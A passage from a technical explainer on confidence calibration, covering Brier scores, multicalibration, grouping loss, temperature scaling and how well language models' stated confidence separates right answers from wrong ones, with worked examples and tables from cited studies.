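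Platt scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error. The predictor's ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006, and its AUROC stayed at 0.88. The self-stated score's ECE fell from 0.07 to 0.009, but the score got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Using the trained predictor, the firm could accept 62 per cent of the answers at 95 per cent accuracy. Of the answers left for review, 43 per cent would be wrong, compared with 19 per cent of all the answers. With the self-stated score, no threshold reached 95 per cent accuracy. On six other collections of questions, the share the firm could accept at that accuracy using the trained predictor fell to 20.7 per cent, even with a newly chosen threshold, though no other method exceeded 0.4 per cent.

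These numbers may not apply elsewhere, because they come from a compressed version of one small model. About 98 per cent of the test answers were to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which the passage contains the answer. The remaining 164 were to questions about common misconceptions. On those, the judge had a slightly higher AUROC than the trained predictor (0.66 against 0.62), but there were too few answers to tell them apart. The comparison also favours the predictor, which was trained on marked answers, nearly all from SQuAD, while the self-stated score had no such training. Both authors work for Egen AI, a consulting company that funded the study, and their code isn't public. The constant's ECE of zero follows from arithmetic and would appear in any study, but the gap between the self-stated score and the trained predictor could be quite different with another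 model, and a larger one might assess itself much better.

### How far the Brier score helps

One response is to use a proper measure such as the Brier score instead of ECE alone. Better resolution lowers the Brier score, so tuning a system to lower that score, unlike tuning for ECE, gives a developer a reason to look for information.

But poor calibration can cancel that reward, as it did for scorer C. In the gating study, the trained predictor only matched the constant's Brier score of 0.16. Three other predictors, which read only the text, had nearly as much resolution but scored worse than the constant, between 0.175 and 0.194. After Platt scaling, the trained predictor's Brier score was 0.09 and the text-only predictors' scores were 0.10, while the self-stated score stayed at 0.15. Comparing Brier scores is much more informative after every method has been recalibrated in the same way.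 Alves and Vermeersch fitted each correction on nine tenths of the answers and applied it to the remaining tenth, so no answer helped set its own score.

A Brier score also doesn't show how much better a classifier could have done. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) point out in *Beyond calibration* that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 might be the best possible, if the outcomes are that unpredictable, or might be missing almost all the information that could predict them.

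### Calibration within groups

A stricter reply keeps calibration as the standard but demands it in more places. *Multicalibration* requires a match at every score level within each of a list of groups, which may overlap:

P(answer is right | score = p and the answer is in group g) = p, for every p and every g on the list

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) explains why a user might want scores that are calibrated within each kind of question. A model is probably much better at naming the capitals of US states than at citing papers on functional analysis. Its scores could be too low for the capitals and too high for the citations, and still be perfectly calibrated over the two together.

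In the running example, multicalibration makes the scores informative by turning scorer A into scorer B. The usual algorithm finds the combination of group and score level with the largest squared gap between score and observed accuracy, weighted by its share of the answers. It moves those scores to the observed accuracy, then repeats. A's 0.70 is 0.20 too low for group one, so those 50 scores rise to 0.90, which lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19. The remaining 0.70s are 0.20 too high for group two, so they drop to 0.50, and the Brier score falls to 0.17.

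All of that information came from the list of groups. If the list had divided the questions into those asked before lunch and those asked after, with 70 per cent right in each, A would have passed unchanged. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) notes more generally that multicalibration may not cover groups that nobody chose in advance. Choosing groups is harder with language models because questions don't come with a list of attributes. Detommaso and colleagues created groups by clustering similar questions and by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt.

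Even when scores are calibrated within sensible groups, accuracy can still vary widely inside each group. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, started with scores that were multicalibrated by topic. Among computer-security answers with scores between 0.70 and 0.80, the mean score was 76.1 per cent and 74.7 per cent of the answers were right, so the scores looked well calibrated. They then split these answers by the model's written reasoning. Where the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, 50.0 per cent were right; where it had not, 90.6 per cent were. The mean scores of the two sets were almost identical. These two sets closely resemble the two groups in the running example.

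Fedorova and colleagues found that adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15.0 per cent on four sets of questions, compared with using topics alone. They tested one model, Qwen3-8B, and needed another language model to read and label the reasoning.

A score that was multicalibrated over a separate group for every possible question and answer would be the best possible predictor, but nobody could estimate it because most of those groups would contain no marked answers. Detommaso and colleagues warn that the algorithm overfits well before there are that many groups, because it adjusts scores to match the accuracy of a handful of answers. Fedorova and colleagues also prove that extra groups can lower the Brier score only if they provide information about the remaining errors that the existing groups don't.

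### Measuring what calibration hides

*Grouping loss* measures the differences in true probability among cases that receive the same score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a calibrated cancer test that gives a group of people a risk of 0.6. Sixty per cent of them do have cancer, but the group could be made up of one half in which everyone has it and another in which only 20 per cent do.

Let q be the chance that an answer is right given everything that could be known about it, and let a be the share of right answers among all those with the same score. For the Brier score, grouping loss is the average of (q − a)². It is part of a three-way split:

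Brier score = reliability term + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The last term, irreducible loss, is the average of q(1 − q), which no scorer could remove. Grouping loss and irreducible loss add up to refinement. If the two groups in the running example capture everything there is to know, then A's Brier score of 0.21 is the sum of 0 calibration loss, 0.04 grouping loss and 0.17 irreducible loss. B has no grouping loss, and its resolution is 0.04, the same as A's grouping loss.

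The value of q is unknown, and Detommaso and colleagues doubt that q always makes sense. A given answer to a given question may simply be right or wrong, which would make q either 1 or 0. On that view, no uncertainty is irreducible, and every imperfect scorer has grouping loss. In practice, the amount of grouping loss depends on what information a scorer could reasonably be expected to use.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take the answers at one score level, divide them into regions by their other features, and measure how much accuracy varies between regions. The estimate misses any variation within a region. For the computer-security answers, the same arithmetic gives a grouping loss of at least 0.04 within that score band.

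Unlike multicalibration, grouping loss only measures the problem. Dey and colleagues show that remapping the score cannot reduce grouping loss, because answers that shared a score before will still share one afterward. Reducing it requires some input besides the score. Their example of minutes and hours has a grouping loss of 0.16, which is its entire Brier score, but an analyst estimating the loss would detect it only by dividing the answers in a relevant way. Dividing them by question length might well reveal none.

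## What does temperature scaling do to the spread and order of scores?

Temperature scaling is the most widely used way to recalibrate a neural network after training. It remaps the scores with one fitted number, T, which makes them all more extreme or all less extreme. This never changes the order of the scores when a model chooses between two options, but it sometimes does when there are three or more, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

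### Logits, softmax and T

A network that chooses among K options first computes a number for each one, called a *logit*, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The *softmax* function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ)

The network picks the option with the largest logit, and the probability of that option serves as the confidence score. Temperature scaling divides every logit by T before applying softmax. For three options with logits 2, 1 and 0, it gives these probabilities:

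| T | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

A T above 1 pulls the top score down towards 1/K, here one third, and a T below 1 pushes it up towards 1. The largest logit stays the largest, so the network still picks the same option and its accuracy doesn't change. (Developers use the same division to make a chatbot's writing more or less random, but there it affects which words the model picks.) Someone who has the probabilities but not the logits can get the same result by raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total.

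As the temperature T rises from near zero to very large values, the top score falls smoothly from 1 to 1/K, where K is the number of options, and so does the mean score over many answers. If a model picks among four options and is right 60 per cent of the time, some value of T will therefore make its mean score exactly 0.60, barring exact ties for first place. This holds even if the scores are unrelated to which answers are right. It fails only for a model that does no better than guessing, because no T can bring the mean below 1/K.

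### Fitting T, and the results from 2017

Guo and colleagues, who introduced temperature scaling as a calibration method, choose the T that gives the lowest average log loss on labeled examples the network did not train on. Log loss here is based on the probability assigned to the right option. The search takes about ten steps and a fraction of a second. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes another approach, trying a range of values and keeping the one with the lowest ECE.

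The examples must be new to the network because its scores on the training data are misleading. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further just by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues thought this might explain the overconfidence they found in the networks of the time. Over one stretch of training, a network's error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while its probabilities for those images got worse, as measured by log loss.

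A single number repaired much of the damage. These are some of their results, with ECE measured over 15 bins:

| Network and task | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-110, photographs in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| DenseNet-161, photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| DAN 3, news articles in 20 categories | 0.080 | 0.041 |

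More flexible methods did no better overall. When Guo and colleagues fitted a separate multiplier for each option, the multipliers came out nearly equal. They also fitted a matrix of about ten thousand numbers for CIFAR-100, which overfitted and raised the ResNet's ECE from 0.165 to 0.255.

These results are now out of date in two respects. Berta and colleagues note that models trained in a single pass over very large datasets are often already well calibrated, although fine-tuning them for a particular task tends to make them miscalibrated. A single T also doesn't always work so well. Le-Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024), in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, found that most of the ImageNet networks they tested were underconfident. For vision transformers, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE only from 0.044 to 0.041. For one vision transformer that sorted images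 into 10,450 categories, it raised the ECE from 0.063 to 0.089.

Le-Coz and colleagues trace part of the problem to how T is fitted. The usual log loss rewards a high probability on the right option. When the network picks a wrong option, fitting lowers that option's score only indirectly, as probability moves to other options. They therefore fitted T to the simpler question of whether the chosen option was right. This helped in many cases, but the ECE of the network with 10,450 categories was still 0.066, no better than before any scaling.

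### Scorer C at different temperatures

Scorer C from the running example gives 0.99 to a group of answers that are right 90 per cent of the time and 0.80 to a group that are right half the time. Suppose each question has two options. The score then depends only on the gap between the two logits, which is the log-odds of the score: ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 for group one and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for group two. Temperature scaling divides both gaps by T:

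| T | Scores, groups one and two | Mean score | Variance of scores | Reliability term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9999 and 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.102 |
| 1 | 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.895 | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| 2.5 | 0.86 and 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 3.35 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.61 and 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.002 | 0.042 |

Resolution is 0.04 and AUROC is 0.74 in every row, because the two groups' scores always differ and group one's is always higher. Any *one-to-one relabelling*, which never gives two different scores the same new score, leaves resolution unchanged.

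A temperature T above 1 pulls each score towards 0.50, but it can either widen or narrow the spread of the scores. C's scores start crowded near the top of the scale, and at T = 2.5 the gap between them widens from 0.19 to 0.23. At T = 10 they are close together again. A developer who judged the scores by their variance would think they had become more informative and then less so, even though the information in them stayed the same.

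The likelihood fit gives a T of about 2.5, which removes four fifths of the reliability term and lowers the Brier score from 0.219 to 0.18. That is now better than the 0.21 of scorer A, which gives every answer 0.70. The mean score is 0.75 and the base rate is 0.70, so the fit doesn't produce average match. Average match requires a T of about 3.35, which leaves group one's scores 0.10 too low and group two's 0.10 too high. ECE is lowest, at 0.08, when T is about 2.1 and the scores are 0.90 and 0.66.

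No value of T calibrates C completely, because one number can't correct two scores that need different adjustments. In the two-option case, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a slope of 1/T and without the constant term that C needs.

D's scores are in the wrong order, and temperature scaling can't reverse them because that would take a negative T. The likelihood fit can only keep increasing T until every score is close to 0.50.

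Even an imperfect correction can matter to a user who takes the scores at face value. If they accept any answer scored 0.80 or higher, they would check nothing at T = 1, but at T = 2.5 they would check group two, where most of the errors are.

Better calibration doesn't guarantee that a threshold will work well. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that save computing by stopping partway when an early answer scores above a threshold. If no stage can classify an image correctly, a calibrated score will be low at every stage, so the network runs to the end and is still wrong. A score used to decide when to stop has to reflect whether further computing would help, as well as whether the current answer is right.

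### How T can change the order

With three or more options, the top score depends on every gap between the top logit and the others. It can be written as

score = 1 ÷ (1 + Σ exp(−gapⱼ/T))

where the sum runs over all the options that the network didn't pick. Two answers can have the same score for different reasons. One may have a single close rival, and the other several weaker ones. A change in T affects these two patterns differently, so the new score isn't simply a relabelling of the old one.

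Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with three options:

| Logits | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

In the top row, both rivals trail by 1. In the bottom row, one rival trails by only 0.1 and the other by 3. At T = 1, the close rival lowers the score of the bottom row's answer, and the distant one has little effect. Raising T makes the rivals more equal, so the top row's answer has two substantial rivals and its score falls faster. The order switches at a T of about 1.7.

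When T is very small, the scores rank answers by the gap between the top two logits. When T is very large, they rank answers by how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits. With only two options, there is only one gap, so both rankings are the same.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that such switches are rare because the scores of two answers are equal only at isolated temperatures, and only if their logits are finely tuned. But the order changes once T passes the crossing point, so in their example any T above 1.7 is enough. How often this happens depends on the logits that real networks produce.

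### Does rescaling improve the ranking in practice?

Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100 with three image networks. Besides ECE, they measured the area between each network's accuracy–coverage curve and the best possible curve for a network of the same accuracy, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. This gap is zero for perfect ordering. The figures, averaged over five runs, appear in Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025):

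| Network | ECE before | ECE after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.031 | 0.032 |

The effect is clearest in the small network, where temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error and left the ordering practically unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the answers, reduced the small network's gap to 0.065. Rabanser and Papernot report that temperature scaling also lowered the ECE without improving the ranking for a language model, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

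Other researchers have found larger effects. Galil and colleagues (2023) found that fitting T by likelihood improved the ranking for some ImageNet networks and worsened it for others. Zhu and colleagues (2022) argued that calibration methods can make errors harder to detect.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested 84 ImageNet networks, using 5,000 images to fit T and 45,000 to measure the result. They compared the usual likelihood-fitted T with one chosen to give the best ranking. Their measure is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one, so lower is better:

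| Network | No scaling | T fitted by likelihood | T fitted for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 0.440 | 0.351 | 0.196 |
| VGG16 | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.184 |

For VGG16, no choice of T made a noticeable difference. EfficientNet is newer and more accurate, but its scores were very poor at identifying its mistakes. Without tuning, its error rate never fell below 5 per cent, however few of its answers a user accepted. Fitting T by likelihood helped somewhat, and choosing T for ranking removed more than half of the shortfall. Temperature scaling can therefore change the order of scores often enough to matter.

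Across all 84 networks, the average gain was 0.037 with the likelihood fit and 0.058 with the ranking fit. These averages are too high for both methods, because Cattelan and Silva counted any gain below 0.01 as zero, including negative gains.

Cattelan and Silva argue that some networks spread too much probability over very unlikely options. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so small probabilities on hundreds of irrelevant ones can add up and distort the top score. A low T reduces the influence of those categories. Consistent with this, ranking EfficientNet's answers by the gap between the top two logits worked about as well as using the best T, at 0.194. Cattelan and Silva suspect that the excess spread comes from training methods that replace a definite label with a softer one, such as "90 per cent cat".

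This also accounts for some of the disagreement. According to Cattelan and Silva, the methods that Zhu and colleagues found harmful include soft-label training. Soft-label training changes the network itself, so it can change what information the scores contain, whereas temperature scaling only rescales a trained network's logits. The temperature that gives the best probabilities also may not give the best ranking. A developer who reports a single fitted temperature as an improvement should say whether it improved the probabilities or the ranking.

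### Why binning creates ties

*Histogram binning* is an older recalibration method. It sorts marked answers into bins by score and replaces every score in a bin with the share of right answers there. Given enough data, it corrects errors of almost any shape, but it gives every answer in a bin the same score.

The result for scorer C depends on the bin boundaries. With ten equal bins, 0.80 and 0.99 are in different bins and become 0.50 and 0.90, so C turns into B, the calibrated scorer that separates the groups. With four equal bins, both scores are in the top bin, between 0.75 and 1, and become 0.70, so C turns into A. The ECE is zero in both cases, but with four bins the resolution drops from 0.04 to zero. Merging scores either lowers resolution or leaves it unchanged.

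*Isotonic regression* chooses the steps from the data and requires that the new scores never fall as the old ones rise. It can create ties too. Because D tends to give higher scores to its wrong answers, isotonic regression gives all 100 answers the same score, 0.70. This raises D's AUROC from 0.26 to 0.50, because AUROC gives more credit for a tie than for a pair in the wrong order, but resolution falls to zero. A user could have learned to trust D's low scores more than its high ones, but can't do so when all the scores are the same.

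Ties matter most when a user wants to accept a particular share of the answers. If 300 answers share the score at the cut-off and there is room for only 100 of them, the user can't use the scores to choose among them. Rabanser and Papernot therefore advise against histogram binning for deciding which answers to accept. Le-Coz and colleagues got the best overall calibration from a version of binning, with ECEs mostly below 0.01, but they recommend temperature scaling or isotonic regression for ranking answers.

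### The loss that remains

No relabelling, however flexible, can bring the loss below the refinement term. Berta and colleagues prove that this term equals the lowest loss that any relabelling of the scores could reach:

refinement = minimum over all functions g of the loss of g(score)

The result holds for any proper measure and any number of options.

In practice, nobody can search over all functions with a limited number of marked answers, so Berta and colleagues use the loss after temperature scaling as an estimate. Guo and colleagues had noticed that a network can keep learning to separate the options after its calibration has started to deteriorate. Berta and colleagues therefore stop training when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, rather than when the ordinary loss is lowest, and then fit the final T. This gave a lower final log loss on most of the image and larger tabular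 datasets they tried.

The estimate of refinement is too high whenever no single T can fully calibrate the scores. For C, the lowest Brier score that any T can reach is about 0.18, slightly above the true refinement of 0.17. For D, the lowest is 0.25, because T can only help by pushing the scores towards 0.50.

Berta and colleagues show that a single temperature T removes all the calibration error in one simple model. The model has two equally common classes, whose examples form identical bell-shaped clouds centred at opposite points. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability. The direction of the weight vector determines how well the classifier separates the classes, and its length determines how confident the scores are. Temperature scaling changes only the length. If the direction separates the classes better than chance,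 some T makes the scores calibrated. If one class is more common or the clouds are off-centre, calibration also requires adding a constant to the total.

Berta and colleagues also state that temperature scaling leaves refinement unchanged. This is compatible with the reordering in Rabanser and Papernot's example because Berta and colleagues consider the full list of K probabilities, while the example concerns only the largest, which is normally all a user sees. Anyone who knows T can recover the old list from the new one, so no information is lost or gained. But changing T can alter how much of that information the largest probability contains.

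## How well do language models' scores separate right answers from wrong ones?

Temperature scaling can't add information to a model's scores, so their usefulness depends on how much information they already contain. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds most AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues' method of grouping sampled answers by meaning averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. Savage and colleagues (2025) got no more than 0.79 from GPT-4 on medical questions, and Kang and colleagues (2025) got 0.68 to 0.72 from GPT-4o-mini on biographies. The review came out in May 2026, but these models date from 2024 or earlier.

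### What an AUROC of 0.71 costs

To show what such figures mean in practice, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers from a model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time. Right answers tended to get higher scores than wrong ones, but the two sets of scores overlapped a lot. They recalibrated the scores until the smoothed ECE fell to 0.014, so any remaining problems had to come from the overlap. The AUROC was 0.71.

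They then withheld the lowest-scored answers until the error rate fell from 25 to 5 per cent, which also discarded 52 per cent of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share of right answers lost is still about 28 per cent, and it falls below 5 per cent only when the AUROC is 0.95 or higher.

The 5 per cent is a share of all the questions, including those that no longer get an answer. Out of 100 questions, about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones remain, so roughly one in eight of the answers a user sees is still wrong. With the score distributions in this simulation, a user who wanted 95 per cent of the accepted answers to be right would have to discard far more of the right answers, about 97 per cent.

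AUROC alone doesn't determine how many right answers a system must withhold to cut its errors by a given amount. Scorer B from the running example has an AUROC of 0.74, only slightly higher. Withholding its weaker group cuts the errors from 30 to 5 per 100 questions and loses 25 of the 70 right answers, or 36 per cent. B does better because most of its errors are in one group. Yona and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish the whole curve of errors against right answers lost.

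### Is 0.85 a ceiling?

Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at telling what they know from what they don't. They conjecture that getting better at this is inherently difficult, and that models may never separate truths from errors perfectly.

The evidence is mostly discouraging. Predictors that read a model's internal state to detect falsehoods often fail on new kinds of questions. Models make some factual errors with high internal confidence. Training that gets models to confess to deliberate rule-breaking doesn't get them to confess to invented facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the models either answered nearly everything and were often wrong, or avoided errors by declining questions they could have answered.

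Yona and colleagues also cite proofs that no computable model can verify every truth. Those proofs rule out perfection, but they don't show that an AUROC of 0.95 on trivia questions is out of reach. The other evidence concerns methods that people have tried so far. Yona and colleagues consider the objection that models may well encode whether a statement is true, but that the tools for reading this are still crude. They reply that this would require a single representation of truth covering every obscure fact, which they doubt exists. But a good score may not need such a universal representation, since several partial signals might be enough.

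Some newer results have an AUROC above 0.85. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues scored each answer by the total probability the model gave to all wordings of that answer. On trivia questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 for three open models, Olmo 3 in two sizes and Marin 8B. The trained predictor in Alves and Vermeersch's gating study reached 0.88 on reading comprehension.

The highest figures come from classifying short requests by what they ask for. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested Jev 1.13 and several versions of Laya, models that choose among options supplied by the caller, and found AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96 on requests in English and Portuguese. In this task the model is given the text it has to classify, whereas answering a trivia question depends on what it learned in training.

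So results above 0.85 are possible. The conjecture still looks plausible for obscure facts recalled from memory, where none of these results reaches 0.95, but nobody has shown that this limit is permanent.

### Stated percentages

When people ask a model how confident it is, its answers are usually less informative than this. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) tested 33 models in March and April 2026 on 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Each model gave its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, without being told to reason first.

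| Model | AUROC of stated confidence on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.806 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.800 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.771 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.765 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.649 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.498 |

Models vary widely in how well their scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and the variation doesn't simply follow size or price. The stated scores of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, separate them much better than those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

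Cacioli's data also bear on the claim that models improve by learning facts. Gemma 3 27B got 321 questions wrong while stating a confidence of 70 or more. Gemma 4 31B got 83 per cent of those right, and its confidence on the rest was almost unchanged. AUROC rose because there were fewer confident errors, as Yona and colleagues would expect. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 fixed only 35 per cent of version 4.1's 80 confident errors, but its mean confidence on the others fell from 89 to 81, and AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798. At least one family of models has therefore got better at giving its wrong answers lower confidence, though AUROC stayed at about 0.80 in versions 4.6 and 4.7.

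The figures are low partly because stated percentages cluster near the top of the scale, which produces many ties. Yang and colleagues prompted 11 models from 2024 for their confidence on ten sets of questions. Average accuracy fell from about 0.9 on the easiest set to 0.5 on the hardest, while confidence stayed high on all of them. Larger models were better calibrated mostly because they were right more often, which brought their accuracy closer to their already high confidence.

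In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) found that GPT-4o was less well calibrated on the harder of two question sets. It answered 90 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07. On the harder SimpleQA, it answered 35 per cent correctly, with an ECE of 0.45.

Models' confidence scores still bunch together. *Pinocchio* (September 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.65 for the stated confidence of three models, and many wrong answers with a stated confidence of 100 per cent. In the same month, Sánchez (2026) tested newer models in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. On 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers scores between 90 and 100, while Anthropic's Fable 5 separated its answers more.

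Sánchez also gave the models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol's mean confidence was 97.9 and it got 97.1 per cent right, so its confidence nearly matched its accuracy on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84.3 per cent right, but its mean confidence was 97.8, so a user comparing the two models by their stated confidence would have seen almost no difference.

The wording of the request can help. Yang and colleagues got the best results from large models with a prompt that defined the score as a probability, explained what it should take into account and gave five examples. It lowered their average ECE to about 0.07, but made small models' scores worse. The smallest model, Gemma 1.1 2B, often just copied a score from the examples.

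Even a model's rank among other models depends on the format. Twenty of Cacioli's models had also taken a test that let them keep or withdraw each answer. How well they separated right answers from wrong ones on that test did not correlate with how well their confidence percentages did so on MMLU.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a July comparison of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better. Several models had worse Brier scores than a "calibrated-random baseline". How bad that is depends on the number of options. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 0.25 every time gets a Brier score of 0.19, which is better than scorer A's 0.21.

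Companies seldom publish any of these measurements. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They want every benchmark to report calibration because a model whose confidence flags its errors is more useful than an equally accurate one whose confidence doesn't. They are right that such a model is more useful, but good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's scores flag any errors, as scorer A shows.

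### Asking before and after the attempt

In *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings*, Kale (2026) compared the confidence that models state before trying a question with the confidence they state after answering it. Kale first showed each model a question, told it not to solve it, and asked how likely it was to succeed. The model then answered the question in a separate request. Finally, Kale showed it the question with its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The test set had 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

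| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

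The big change is in Claude's confidence on mathematics problems. Before solving, its confidence was no better than chance at predicting which problems it would get right, but afterwards it was quite informative. One possible reason is that the errors are slips that only show up in the working. Another is that Kale cut off every reply at 450 tokens, which isn't much for a hard problem, and an unfinished solution is easy to recognise as a failure.

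Claude's scores got worse in logic, and Kale suggests that writing out the reasoning can produce false certainty. The rise in ECE is well outside the margin of error, but the 95 per cent intervals for the two AUROCs overlap, so the ranking may not have changed much.

Better calibration often came without better discrimination in these results. For GPT-5.4 on logic, asking afterwards reduced calibration error by about 0.2 but barely changed AUROC. Claude had by far the lowest ECE on trivia, yet GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher AUROC on mathematics with an ECE four times as high.

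Kale also sorted 200 wrong answers by cause. Answers containing invented facts, which readers would most want a score to help them catch, had the highest average confidence of any type, at 0.84 before the attempt and 0.76 after it.

Translating the questions into Marathi changed ECE only modestly. But on 201 questions that native speakers wrote about local events, AUROC after answering was just 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 for Claude. Kale warns that these questions also differ from the translated ones in other ways, so their local subject matter may not fully explain the low AUROC.

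### Same answer, different wording

If a model gives the same answer to two phrasings of a question, the score should be about the same for both. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with five scoring methods and nine models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Qwen2.5.

To test stated confidence, they kept the answer fixed and asked for the score in seven ways. They switched between scales, replaced "probability" with "certainty" or "confidence", and had the model choose from phrases such as "almost certain". For one GPT-4o answer about a children's television series, the stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Such swings were larger on average for stated confidence than for the other methods.

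The method with the highest AUROC also gave unsteady scores. It asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the word "True" as the score. When Xia and colleagues reworded the original request without changing the answer, the score for that same GPT-4o answer ranged from 0.38 to 1.00. An AUROC measured with one fixed prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones when users write their own prompts.

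They also kept the question the same and changed the answer. A large Mistral model, asked for the genre of the situation comedy *Amen*, answered drama, rap, rock and reggae on different attempts, with a stated confidence between 0.85 and 0.95 every time. Platt-scaled token probabilities had among the best Brier scores and AUROCs overall, but they changed less when the answer changed than random numbers did.

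### When the model learns something new

A score should also rise when a model learns an answer it used to get wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this with versions of the same model saved at different points in its training. The versions' scores had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then took the scores an early version had given its own answers and applied them to later versions' answers to the same trivia questions. The AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.85. The early scores were not based on the later answers, but they could still separate right answers from wrong ones because questions that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the next.

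To remove that advantage, Wang and colleagues kept only the questions that one version got right and another got wrong. The question is the same in both cases, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. On these questions, copied scores fall to exactly 0.5 and the probability-based scores to between 0.73 and 0.82.

Part of what remains is there because later versions know more. Simply giving every later version a higher score gets 0.63 to 0.78. The scores do follow changes in knowledge, but weakly. When Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to facts learned and facts lost, the right answer had the higher score about 63 to 68 per cent of the time, where chance is 50.

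### Easy subjects and hard subjects

Xia and colleagues simulated how well a score would perform if it depended only on the question's difficulty and not on the answer. Each question's difficulty is the chance of getting it wrong, between 0 and 1, and the score is 1 minus the difficulty. The score's ECE is close to zero and its Brier score is 0.17. Its AUROC is 0.83, near the top of the range that Yona and colleagues report for real models.

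*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula that shows where such a figure comes from. If a share λ of the pairs that AUROC compares comes from within the same group, then

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

Suppose scorer B's two groups are an easy subject and a hard one. Of its 2,100 pairs, 850 are within a subject, and all of these are ties. The other 1,250 are between subjects, and the right answer scores higher in 1,125 of them, or 90%. So λ is 850/2,100 = 0.405, and the pooled AUROC is 0.405 × 0.5 + 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.74.

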